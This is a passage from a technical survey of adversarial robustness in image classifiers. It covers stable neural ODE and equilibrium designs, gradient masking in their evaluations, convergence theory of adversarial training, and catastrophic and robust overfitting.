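| SOBlock | Runge–Kutta, fixed steps | 92.06 | 0 | 0 |
| SOBlock | Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22 | 71.20 | 63.20 |
| SOBlock | Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32 | 63.87 | 46.20 |
| Neural ODE | Euler, fixed steps | 87.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural ODE | Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41 | 42.69 | 13.14 |
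| Neural ODE | Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 87.54 | 36.19 | 7.75 |

The networks appear robust only with adaptive steps. If the stability of the equation were responsible, the fixed-step SOBlocks should also show some robustness, but they show none.

Two results fit this explanation less well. SOBlock kept 46% accuracy even with a tolerance of 0.001, where the disturbance from the step sizes should be slight. CW also computed its gradients through the same solver and reduced SOBlock's accuracy to zero, so the gradients must have been useful for at least one loss.

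Errors in the computed gradients could explain both findings. Many neural ODEs compute gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards in time. If an adaptive solver does this with an absolute tolerance, its errors may be as large as the tolerance, however small the true gradient is. Cross-entropy has tiny gradients on images that the network classifies with great confidence, so the errors can be larger than the gradients themselves, while a margin loss keeps its gradients large. Fixed-step solvers have no such tolerance. This is a conjecture about these experiments, but multiplying the loss by 1,000 would be an easy way to test it. If the gradients were exact, this would leave every sign step unchanged, so a drop in accuracy would mean that the solver's tolerance had been weakening the attack.

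Each row of the table also uses a network with different weights. A cleaner experiment would train one network, compute the perturbations with a fixed-step solver, and test them on the same weights with the adaptive solver.

The objection does not apply to the results of Yan and colleagues, because they used the Euler method with a fixed step of 0.1. Their neural ODEs may well be somewhat harder to attack than ordinary networks of the same size. But Yan and colleagues tested only random noise, FGSM and PGD, so it is unknown whether the advantage would hold against attacks that use a margin loss or no gradients.

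### Approximate gradients in equilibrium models

Deep equilibrium models, which use a solver to find a fixed point, have a similar difficulty. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) reports that experiments contradicted researchers' expectation that these models would withstand small perturbations. They expected this because a fixed point can attract nearby states, but an attacker who changes the image moves the fixed point itself.

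The same paper warns that earlier studies attacked equilibrium models with approximate gradients, so their results may reflect gradient masking. It cites *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023), among other works, on this point.

The exact gradient contains the inverse of $I - A$, where $A$ is the matrix of derivatives of the layer with respect to the state. To save computation, one can use the series

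$$(I - A)^{-1} = I + A + A^2 + \dots$$

and keep only the first few terms. This can turn an attack around. Take a model with two pixels and two state values, whose fixed point satisfies

$$z_1 = x_1 - 3z_2, \qquad z_2 = x_2,$$

and let the loss be $z_1 + z_2$. In terms of the pixels, the loss is $x_1 - 2x_2$, with gradient $(1, -2)$. FGSM with this gradient raises the loss by $3\varepsilon$. If the attacker keeps only the first term of the series, the computed gradient is $(1, 1)$, and the same attack lowers the loss by $\varepsilon$. Stopping the solver early adds another error.

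An attacker can avoid both errors by using the intermediate states. If the solver repeats the layer $N$ times, the model is an ordinary network of $N$ layers with shared weights. Differentiating through all $N$ states gives the exact gradient of what the classifier computes, even if the solver has not converged. In the example, starting from zero, two repetitions already give $(1, -2)$. This method requires keeping all $N$ states in memory, which equilibrium models normally avoid.

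Many equilibrium models use faster solvers, such as Broyden's method, whose successive states are not related by one application of the layer. The attacker can then compute the perturbation on a version of the model that uses simple iteration, provided that it converges to the same point. The attacker can also maximise the loss at several intermediate states, in case the last one gives a poor gradient. For a fair evaluation, the final image must still fool the original model with its original solver.

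Intermediate states can also help the defender. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, found that adversarial training controls these states too weakly and that predictions read from them are typically uncertain. They therefore compute part of the training loss at randomly chosen intermediate states. They also keep adjusting the input as the state evolves to make the prediction more certain. They report that the two methods substantially increase robustness and that the resulting models outperform strong ordinary networks.

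Both methods build on adversarial training, so they do not show that a fixed point alone protects a classifier. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* concludes that a fixed point alone is not enough, and says that this is why researchers often combine equilibrium models with adversarial training. Adjusting the input also makes testing harder. If the adjustments are part of the classifier, the attack must differentiate through them too, or it will target a function other than the full classifier.

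### Later stable designs

The table below gives results for the designs from earlier sections. Each budget limits the largest change to any pixel value. The CIFAR-10 figures, including those for SODEF and LyaNet, come from experiments by Luo and colleagues, who used a ResNet-18 as the feature extractor for all the networks. The figures for the contractive neural ODE come from Zakwan and colleagues. Jitter is another iterative gradient attack.

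| Design | Data set | Budget | Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Attack adapted to the design | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SODEF | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | PGD | 57.36 | No | No |
| SODEF | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Jitter | 29.95 | No | No |
| LyaNet | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Jitter | 30.28 | No | No |
| LyaNet | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | AutoAttack | 4.32 | No | No |
| Zubov-Net | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | PGD | 59.94 | Partly | No |
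| Zubov-Net | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Jitter | 44.87 | Partly | No |
| Zubov-Net | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | PGD | 59.37 | Partly | No |
| Zubov-Net | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | AutoAttack | 6.84 | Partly | No |
| Zubov-Net | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | AutoAttack | 25.81 | Partly | Yes (TRADES) |
| Contractive neural ODE | MNIST | 0.03 | PGD | 66 | No | No |
| Contractive neural ODE | Fashion-MNIST | 0.03 | PGD | 26 | No | No |

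"Partly" means that Luo and colleagues attacked the whole of Zubov-Net, including its unusual classifier, and derived suitable scores from it. They did not otherwise tailor the attacks. They call AutoAttack adaptive, but it runs the same four attacks on every network. In the stricter sense, someone designs an adaptive attack against a particular defence after studying how that defence works.

The PGD accuracies on CIFAR-10 are too high to believe. In the same experiments, an undefended ResNet-18 kept 52.48% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 51.97% at 16/255. Doubling the budget should have lowered its accuracy by far more than half a point. FGSM reduced accuracy further, to 39.66% and 30.99%, even though it takes only a single step. Something evidently went wrong with PGD on the undefended network, and there is no reason to trust the PGD results for the other networks.

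Zubov-Net's accuracy fell sharply under stronger attacks. At a perturbation size of 16/255, it was 59.37% under PGD, 24.91% under Square (the gradient-free random search in AutoAttack), and 6.84% under the full AutoAttack suite. LyaNet's accuracy fell from 55.16% under PGD to 4.32% under AutoAttack. A third stable design, which projects the flow so that it always approaches a fixed point, had 3.31% accuracy under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack comparison did not include SODEF, whose lowest accuracy at 8/255 was 29.95%, under Jitter.

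Zubov-Net still did better than the other stable designs under every attack in the table, but the ablation experiments suggest that its shaped basins are not the main reason. Under Jitter, the undefended ResNet-18 kept 18.30% accuracy and the full method kept 44.87%. Without the consistency and separation losses, which shape the basins, the network kept 42.94%, so 24.6 of the 26.6 points gained came without any training for stability. Those points may come from the new classifier, which scores each class by a convex function of the state, but the classifier's flattened outputs could also be masking gradients.

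Two further experiments count against the idea that settling at a class's fixed point makes the network robust. When Luo and colleagues relaxed Zubov's equation so that states could approach the fixed point faster, the average pull roughly doubled, but accuracy fell under every perturbation they tried. Accuracy also fell when the flow had more time to settle. As the integration time rose from 1 to 2 and then 5, accuracy under Auto-PGD dropped from 58.03% to 56.75% and then 56.25%. These differences are small and the attack was weak, but accuracy should have risen if settling made the network more robust.

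### Comparison with adversarially trained networks

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the ResNet-18 from *RobustBench* in the previous section has 56.66% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the WideResNet-28-10 has 59.53%. The results above include no AutoAttack score at this budget for Zubov-Net without adversarial training, but its true robust accuracy cannot exceed its 44.87% accuracy under Jitter. It is therefore at least 11 points behind the ResNet-18, which uses the same type of feature extractor. For SODEF and LyaNet, the gap is at least 26 points.

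Luo and colleagues ran their own AutoAttack tests at 16/255 on three adversarially trained networks with clean accuracies of 87% to 88%. Under attack, these networks kept between 12.25% and 25.13% accuracy, compared with 6.84% for Zubov-Net. Adding TRADES to Zubov-Net raised its accuracy to 25.81%, 0.7 points above the best of the three. Retraining with different initial weights could easily change a result by that much.

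The contractive neural ODE was tested only on small perturbations. Its largest budget, 0.03, is a tenth of the standard one if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for MNIST. At that budget, its accuracy under PGD was 66%, compared with 36% for the same network without the penalty. The improvement is substantial, but Mądry and colleagues' network is more accurate at ten times the budget and against a stronger attack.

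### The defenders' checks

Some designers of stable networks have tried to answer Huang and colleagues' objection. Zakwan and colleagues used fixed Euler steps, so adaptive step sizes cannot explain their results. They also ran a transfer test on MNIST with a budget of 0.03. PGD using the contractive network's own gradients reduced its accuracy to 64.9%, while perturbations computed on the unpenalised network reduced it to only 89.3%. The direct attack was stronger, as expected when gradients are informative.

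They conclude that the penalty does not mask gradients, which is slightly too strong because the test can reveal masking but cannot rule it out. If the perturbations from the other network transfer badly, a direct attack will outperform them even when masked gradients weaken it. Still, the contractive network passes a check that others fail.

Zubov-Net is one network that fails this test. At a perturbation size of 16/255, its accuracy was 59.37% under PGD through its own gradients, but only 23.11% under perturbations that Luo and colleagues computed on a plain neural ODE and a ResNet-18. The attack with full access to Zubov-Net was therefore much weaker than the attack computed without access to it.

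Luo and colleagues also replaced the adaptive solver with fixed steps of 0.1. Accuracy under Auto-PGD fell only from 58.03% to 56.62% with a Runge–Kutta solver and to 56.21% with Euler steps. So adaptive steps are not the main reason for this network's high scores, although they were for SOBlock. But the test does not rule out other causes of misleading gradients, and the undefended ResNet-18, which has no solver, also kept 50.43% accuracy under the same attack.

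Tests with random noise give better evidence for stable designs, because the noise does not use gradients and so gradient masking cannot inflate the results. Zubov-Net averaged 78.59% accuracy over eight kinds of image corruption on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.48% for SODEF and 73.67% for the ResNet-18. On MNIST under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the contractive neural ODE had 79% accuracy, compared with 45% without the penalty. These gains are real, but they are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who chooses the direction of the perturbation.

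### What would settle the remaining claims

The claim that a stable flow can replace adversarial training has failed wherever researchers have tested it with strong attacks on CIFAR-10. These failures do not affect certificates from Lipschitz bounds, which gradient masking cannot inflate because they do not depend on an attack. Yan and colleagues and Zakwan and colleagues make the more modest claim that some stable networks are harder to fool than undefended networks of the same size. This is plausible at small perturbation budgets but has not been tested with strong attacks.

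That claim would be easy to test. The attacker should first run the same attacks on the undefended network. If that network keeps half its accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, the attacks need fixing before they are used on the defence. They should include a margin loss and a gradient-free search, with enough steps that adding more does not change the result. For a neural ODE, the attacker should compute gradients through a fixed-step solver, then test the resulting images on the original solver with the same weights. For an equilibrium model, the attacker should compute gradients through the states the solver visits.

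Evidence on whether stability adds anything to adversarial training so far rests on differences of about one percentage point. Testing this requires two networks of the same size and training budget, one with the stability term and one without, each trained several times and attacked with AutoAttack at 8/255. The comparison should also include a network with a freely trained flow, because a gain from the extra layers could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of stability.

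## Does adversarial training settle at a robust classifier?

Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even under attack:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Gradient flow on a fixed loss can only go downhill, so it can't return to where it started. Adversarial training has no such guarantee, because it updates the weights to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it.

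### A game that circles

Take one weight, one pixel and the loss $\theta\delta$. The solution is $(0,0)$, where neither player gains by moving. If both follow their gradients continuously, then $\dot\theta = -\delta$ and $\dot\delta = \theta$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\theta^2 + \delta^2\big) = -2\theta\delta + 2\delta\theta = 0,$$

and the pair circles the solution for ever. With simultaneous steps of size $h$, the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of $1 + h^2$ per round. For $h = 0.1$, the distance grows about 1.64 times in 100 rounds. This is the same rotation that made Euler steps expansive in the layers of stable networks.

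The order of moves matters. If the attacker steps after the weight update, using the new weight, the distance stays within about 5% of a constant, but the pair still never settles.

Adversarial training avoids the rotation because it restarts the attack for every batch and holds the weights fixed while the attack runs. Suppose the attacker has a budget of 1 and takes ten gradient steps of size 0.1 from $\delta = 0$. For $|\theta| \le 1$, the attack ends at $\delta = \theta$, and a weight update with step size 0.1 then multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9. The weight converges to 0 even though the attacker has not found the best perturbation.

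An attacker who does find it turns the game into ordinary minimisation. With $|\delta| \le \varepsilon$,

$$\max_\delta\ \theta\delta = \varepsilon|\theta|,$$

which has a single minimum at 0. The weight now moves towards 0 at constant speed. Steps of a fixed size usually end by jumping back and forth across it, and gradually shrinking steps converge.

### Danskin's theorem

To minimise the worst-case loss $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, one needs its gradient, and the best perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem removes the need to differentiate through the attack. It requires a compact set $S$ of perturbations and a loss that is differentiable in $\theta$, with a gradient that is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. Then for every direction $v$,

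$$\phi'(\theta; v) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} v^\top \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of best perturbations. If there is only one, $\nabla\phi$ is simply the ordinary weight gradient at the perturbed image.

Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger corollary that a step against the gradient at any best perturbation lowers $\phi$ unless that gradient is zero. They proved that a step along the gradient raises $\phi$, but this doesn't imply that the opposite step lowers it. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). A simple counterexample is $\ell = \theta_1 + 2\theta_2\delta$ with $|\delta| \le 1$, for which $\phi = \theta_1 + 2|\theta_2|$. At $\theta_2 = 0$ all perturbations give the same loss, and the gradient at $\delta = 1$ is $(1,2)$. A step of 0.1 times this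 gradient in the opposite direction lowers $\theta_1$ by 0.1 but moves $\theta_2$ to $-0.2$, so $\phi$ rises by 0.3. The average of the gradients at $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$ is $(1,0)$, and a step against this average lowers $\phi$.

Latorre and colleagues' alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction, computes the weight gradients for several adversarial examples and looks for their best combination, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But they acknowledge that PGD training still works better for ReLU networks with batch normalisation, and that current theory can't explain why.

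Part of the reason may be that later steps soon correct a step in a bad direction. In the example, if training starts at $\theta_2 = 0.01$, where the best perturbation is unique, the first step of 0.1 raises $\phi$ by 0.26 because it jumps across the kink. The second step jumps back, and $\phi$ is then 0.2 lower than at the start.

The theorem also assumes that the attack finds a true maximum, which PGD may not do. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so the training step still makes progress against an attacker confined to that set. This guarantee is weaker and doesn't cover attacks that stop short of any maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial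 Robustness* (2023) warns that a wrong perturbation can even give a zero gradient and halt training, as happens with the loss $\theta\delta$ if the attack stays at $\delta = 0$.

In practice, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily. Convergence theorems try to explain why.

### Convergence in very wide networks

The main theorems borrow an argument from online learning, in which a learner faces a new loss in each round. Let $\ell_t(W)$ be the training loss of weights $W$ on the images that the attacker produced in round $t$. If each $\ell_t$ is convex, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ satisfies

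$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(W_t) \ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(W^*) + \frac{D^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}$$

for any fixed comparison weights $W^*$, where $D$ is the distance from the initial weights to $W^*$ and $G$ is the largest gradient. The attacker aimed at $W_t$, so its images can't hurt $W^*$ more than the worst attack on $W^*$ would. The average loss under attack therefore approaches the worst-case loss of $W^*$ or falls below it. With $D = G = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the last two terms add up to 0.01 after 10,000 rounds.

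A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, but if the layers are wide enough, training hardly moves the weights and the output is almost linear in them. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) used this in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* to prove convergence for ReLU networks of any depth $H$, provided that each update ends by projecting the weights back to a small region around their initial values. To guarantee that training comes within $\tau$ of the best worst-case loss in that region, their proof requires a width of at least order $H^{16}/\tau^7$, among other requirements. For ten layers and $\tau = 0.1$, that is $10^{23}$ units per layer, ignoring constants.

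The guarantee covers only the attack used in training. That can be any attack, including one that leaves every image unchanged, in which case the guarantee describes ordinary training. It also covers only the best weights visited during the run, so later weights may be worse.

Nor does the convergence theorem establish that the region contains a robust network. Gao and colleagues prove this separately, but for two-layer networks with one specific activation the width they need grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, replaced the exponential with a polynomial for two-layer ReLU networks. They scale the images to length 1 and assume that any two of the $n$ training images are at least $s$ apart, with $s$ more than twice the Euclidean budget $\rho$. The width is polynomial in the number of pixels and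 in

$$\left(\frac{n}{\tau}\right)^{1/\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = s(s - 2\rho).$$

If $s = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.05$, then $\gamma = 0.2$. For 50,000 images and $\tau = 0.1$, the expression is about $3 \times 10^{28}$, so the width, though polynomial, is still far larger than that of any real network.

Their proof constructs a function that returns $y_i$ for inputs close to training image $x_i$ and roughly zero elsewhere, then shows that a network near the initial weights can approximate it. This is enough for a low worst-case loss on the training images, but the function would be useless for classifying new ones. Neither theorem bounds robust accuracy on test images.

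Gao and colleagues also showed that robustness needs more capacity. A class of networks that can fit any labels on $n$ well-separated points in $d$ dimensions, and keep each label constant within a fixed distance of its point, must have a VC dimension of at least order $nd$. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points to which a class of classifiers can give every possible labelling.) A VC dimension of order $n\log n$ is enough to fit the points alone. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice. Small networks learned to classify clean images, but predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

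### Which classifier the weights approach

Linear classifiers allow a more precise answer. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied two classes that a linear classifier $w^\top x$ can separate, using the exponential loss. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst-case loss on one image is

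$$\exp\big(-y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big),$$

because the best attack lowers the correct output by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. As long as some linear classifier withstands the attack on every training image, this loss has no finite minimum. The weights grow for ever and only their direction converges, as in training without attacks. If the budget is too large for any linear classifier, the weights do settle at a finite point. In this setting, then, they come to rest only when full robustness on the training images is impossible.

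The limiting direction puts the boundary as far as possible, in Euclidean distance, from the attacked images. Take two training images, $(1, 0.2)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1, -0.2)$ with label $-1$. Ordinary training tends to the direction $(1, 0.2)$, and an attacker must change each pixel by 0.87 to reach its boundary. With a training budget of 0.1, the limit is $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the required change is 0.92. With any budget from 0.2 up to 1, adversarial training drops the second pixel, which an attacker can reverse. The limit is then $(1, 0)$ and the required change is 1, the largest possible.

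If the training attack has a Euclidean budget, adversarial training has the same limit as clean training, because the maximum-margin classifier is already the most robust one in that norm. Adversarial training approaches this limit faster if the budget is chosen to suit the number of steps $T$. Its error in direction after $T$ steps is then of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\log T$ for clean training.

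Lyu and Zhu, in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to homogeneous networks trained by gradient flow on FGSM or PGD examples. The direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of a problem that maximises the margin on adversarial examples. This result has the same limits as similar results for ordinary training. The margin is also measured on examples from the training attack, so a network that withstands FGSM and nothing else could in principle have a large margin.

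### Keeping most of the attack in the first layer

A seven-step attack makes each weight update about eight times as expensive, because every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. *You Only Propagate Once* (2019) reduces this cost with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition from optimal control that an optimal sequence of actions must satisfy. The layers are the time steps and their weights are the actions. Let $z_{j+1} = f_j(z_j, \theta_j)$ be the output of layer $j$, with $z_0 = x + \delta$, and let $p_j = \partial\ell/\partial z_j$ be the sensitivity of the loss to each representation. The principle gives each layer its own objective,

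$$H_j = p_{j+1}^\top f_j(z_j, \theta_j),$$

with the sensitivities held fixed. The perturbation enters directly only in $H_0 = p_1^\top f_0(x+\delta, \theta_0)$. The attacker can therefore compute $p_1$ with one full pass and then take several steps that use only the first layer. Five full passes with three steps after each move the image 15 times.

The first step after each full pass uses the exact gradient, but then $p_1$ goes out of date, because it depends on the perturbation through the later layers. If the first layer is linear, the gradient of $H_0$ doesn't change between full passes, and three sign steps of size $\alpha$ are the same as one step of $3\alpha$, apart from clipping. The method then amounts to PGD with fewer, larger steps.

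### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on single FGSM steps takes even less compute, but it can fail completely. One of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 networks, trained on FGSM examples, had 90.3% accuracy on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under seven-step PGD. It classified the FGSM images better than the clean ones, so FGSM was adding information about the label.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let the margin of an image under a perturbation $d \in [-1, 1]$ be

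$$m(d) = 1 - 6d + 7d^2 .$$

At $d = 0$ the margin falls as $d$ rises, so FGSM moves to $d = 1$. The margin there is 2, twice that of the clean image, so training on that point changes the classifier very little. But the margin is negative around $d = 0.43$, and a single PGD step of 0.25 causes an error.

Wong and co-authors (2020) revived single-step training by starting FGSM from a random point, and identified the sudden collapse now known as catastrophic overfitting. That year, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a penalty that keeps gradients aligned within the budget. In the example above, the penalty would act on the change in slope from $-6$ at the image to $+8$ at the FGSM point.

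Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse batch by batch. An 18-layer residual network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 fell from 45% accuracy under ten-step PGD to 0.5% in one epoch, and finer checkpoints showed that the drop took about 75 batches. In a run with checkpoints every 100 batches, two successive ones gave these values:

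| | Before | 100 batches later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 73 | 80 |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD (%) | 44 | 11 |
| Cosine similarity of the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The similarity began to fall 200 to 300 batches before the accuracy did, too short a warning to notice in a log kept once per epoch. Weak attacks were also misleading, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke the network.

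Pan also compared the weights with their exponential moving average, which gives recent weights more influence. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the FGSM training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while PGD accuracy fell by about three quarters. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to bring the weights back. This is the clearest dynamical account of the collapse so far. The loss is nearly flat in that direction because the FGSM attack depends on the weights and stops being effective as they move.

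Pan's explanation of why the averaged weights stay robust is less convincing. Pan describes the drift as random, so that averaging cancels it. But the average of a random walk also wanders, with about a third of the walk's variance, and all three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, which suggests a systematic drift. Part of the effect is delay. Each update moves the average 0.05% of the way to the current weights, so after 100 batches the new weights make up only 5% of it. Delay can't explain the whole effect, though, because the average never collapsed in 7 of the 11 other runs where the current weights did.

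The remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than a threshold. This fails for plain FGSM training because, according to Pan, the average deteriorates along with the weights. It works when the training loss also penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs with this loss collapsed without resets, and none did with them. Networks trained with this loss and resets reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is 0.25 points above a multi-step reference that took about twice as much computation to train.

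*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares what the collapsed network has learned to a backdoor, which makes a network respond to a hidden trigger in the image. Here the trigger is the FGSM perturbation, which carries a pattern specific to the class. That would explain why Mądry and colleagues' network did better on attacked images. The proposed remedies include fine-tuning, resetting some weights and suppressing unusually large weight deviations.

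*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely forgets the features that several classes share. This forgetting may be a consequence of the collapse rather than its cause, since the paper compares checkpoints from before and after it.

### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training fails more slowly, as Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020. The loss on attacked training images keeps falling while robust accuracy on test images declines. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) followed the test images that lost their robustness between the best checkpoint and the last, and found that the network still classified them correctly without an attack. The proposed explanation is that the network keeps the useful features but also memorises noise in the training images, which gives the attacker more to exploit.

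A linear example makes the mechanism concrete. Let each of 100 training images be $x_i = y_i u + \xi_i$, where $u$ is a useful feature of length 1 and $\xi_i$ is random noise of length 10 in 10,000 dimensions, so the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal. Compare the classifier $w = u$ with one that also memorises the noise,

$$w = u + 0.01\sum_i y_i\xi_i .$$

| Classifier | Distance to the boundary, training images | Distance to the boundary, new images |
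| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Feature and noise | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The distances are approximate averages. Memorising the noise doubles the classifier's output on training images and leaves it unchanged on new ones, but also makes the weight vector $\sqrt2$ times longer. If an attack can move each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8, the second classifier still labels typical training images correctly but mislabels typical new ones, although it labels almost all clean images correctly.

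The second classifier is also, up to small fluctuations, the maximum-margin solution, so adversarial training with that budget converges to it by the theorem of Li and colleagues. Training can thus converge to a robust margin on the training images while the classifier remains fragile on new ones. The example doesn't reproduce the gradual decline, because a linear classifier that starts from zero picks up the noise with its first update. Deep networks presumably learn the shared features first.

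Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) found in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* that adversarial training helps when there is enough data, but with little data it can reduce robust accuracy for certain perceptible perturbations.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) includes among the remedies label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly uncertain, and perturbing the weights as well as the images during training. Pan also follows the standard protocol of keeping the weights with the best validation accuracy under PGD, so the classifier that researchers report is often not the final one from training.

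### Whether the players should share a loss

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace such failures to the game itself. Both players' true objective is the classification error, but the error on each example is either 0 or 1 and gives no useful gradient, so both use cross-entropy instead. This is sound for the defender, because a wrong label means a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2$, the threshold in LyaNet's guarantee. Cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$ is therefore an upper bound on the error, and minimizing it limits the errors. The attacker maximizes the same upper bound, which need not produce an error. As the earlier three-class example showed, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy can leave the label correct while another perturbation changes it.

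Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives. The defender still minimises a smooth loss on the attacked images, while the attacker looks for classification errors. It can do this by maximising the difference between the highest wrong-class logit and the correct class's logit, which is the numerator of Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio.

If the true maximum of the cross-entropy within the budget is below $\log 2$, no allowed perturbation changes the label, so the claim that the shared loss voids all guarantees of robustness is too strong. But this guarantee requires the exact maximum, and PGD gives only a lower bound on it.

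The BETA algorithm reached robustness comparable to standard adversarial training without robust overfitting. This is some evidence that the attacker's objective matters, but the objective can't be the only cause of overfitting. With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the difference between the wrong class's score and the correct one's, and rises with it. An attacker maximising cross-entropy therefore chooses the same perturbation as one maximising that difference, and the linear classifier that memorises noise is equally fragile against both.
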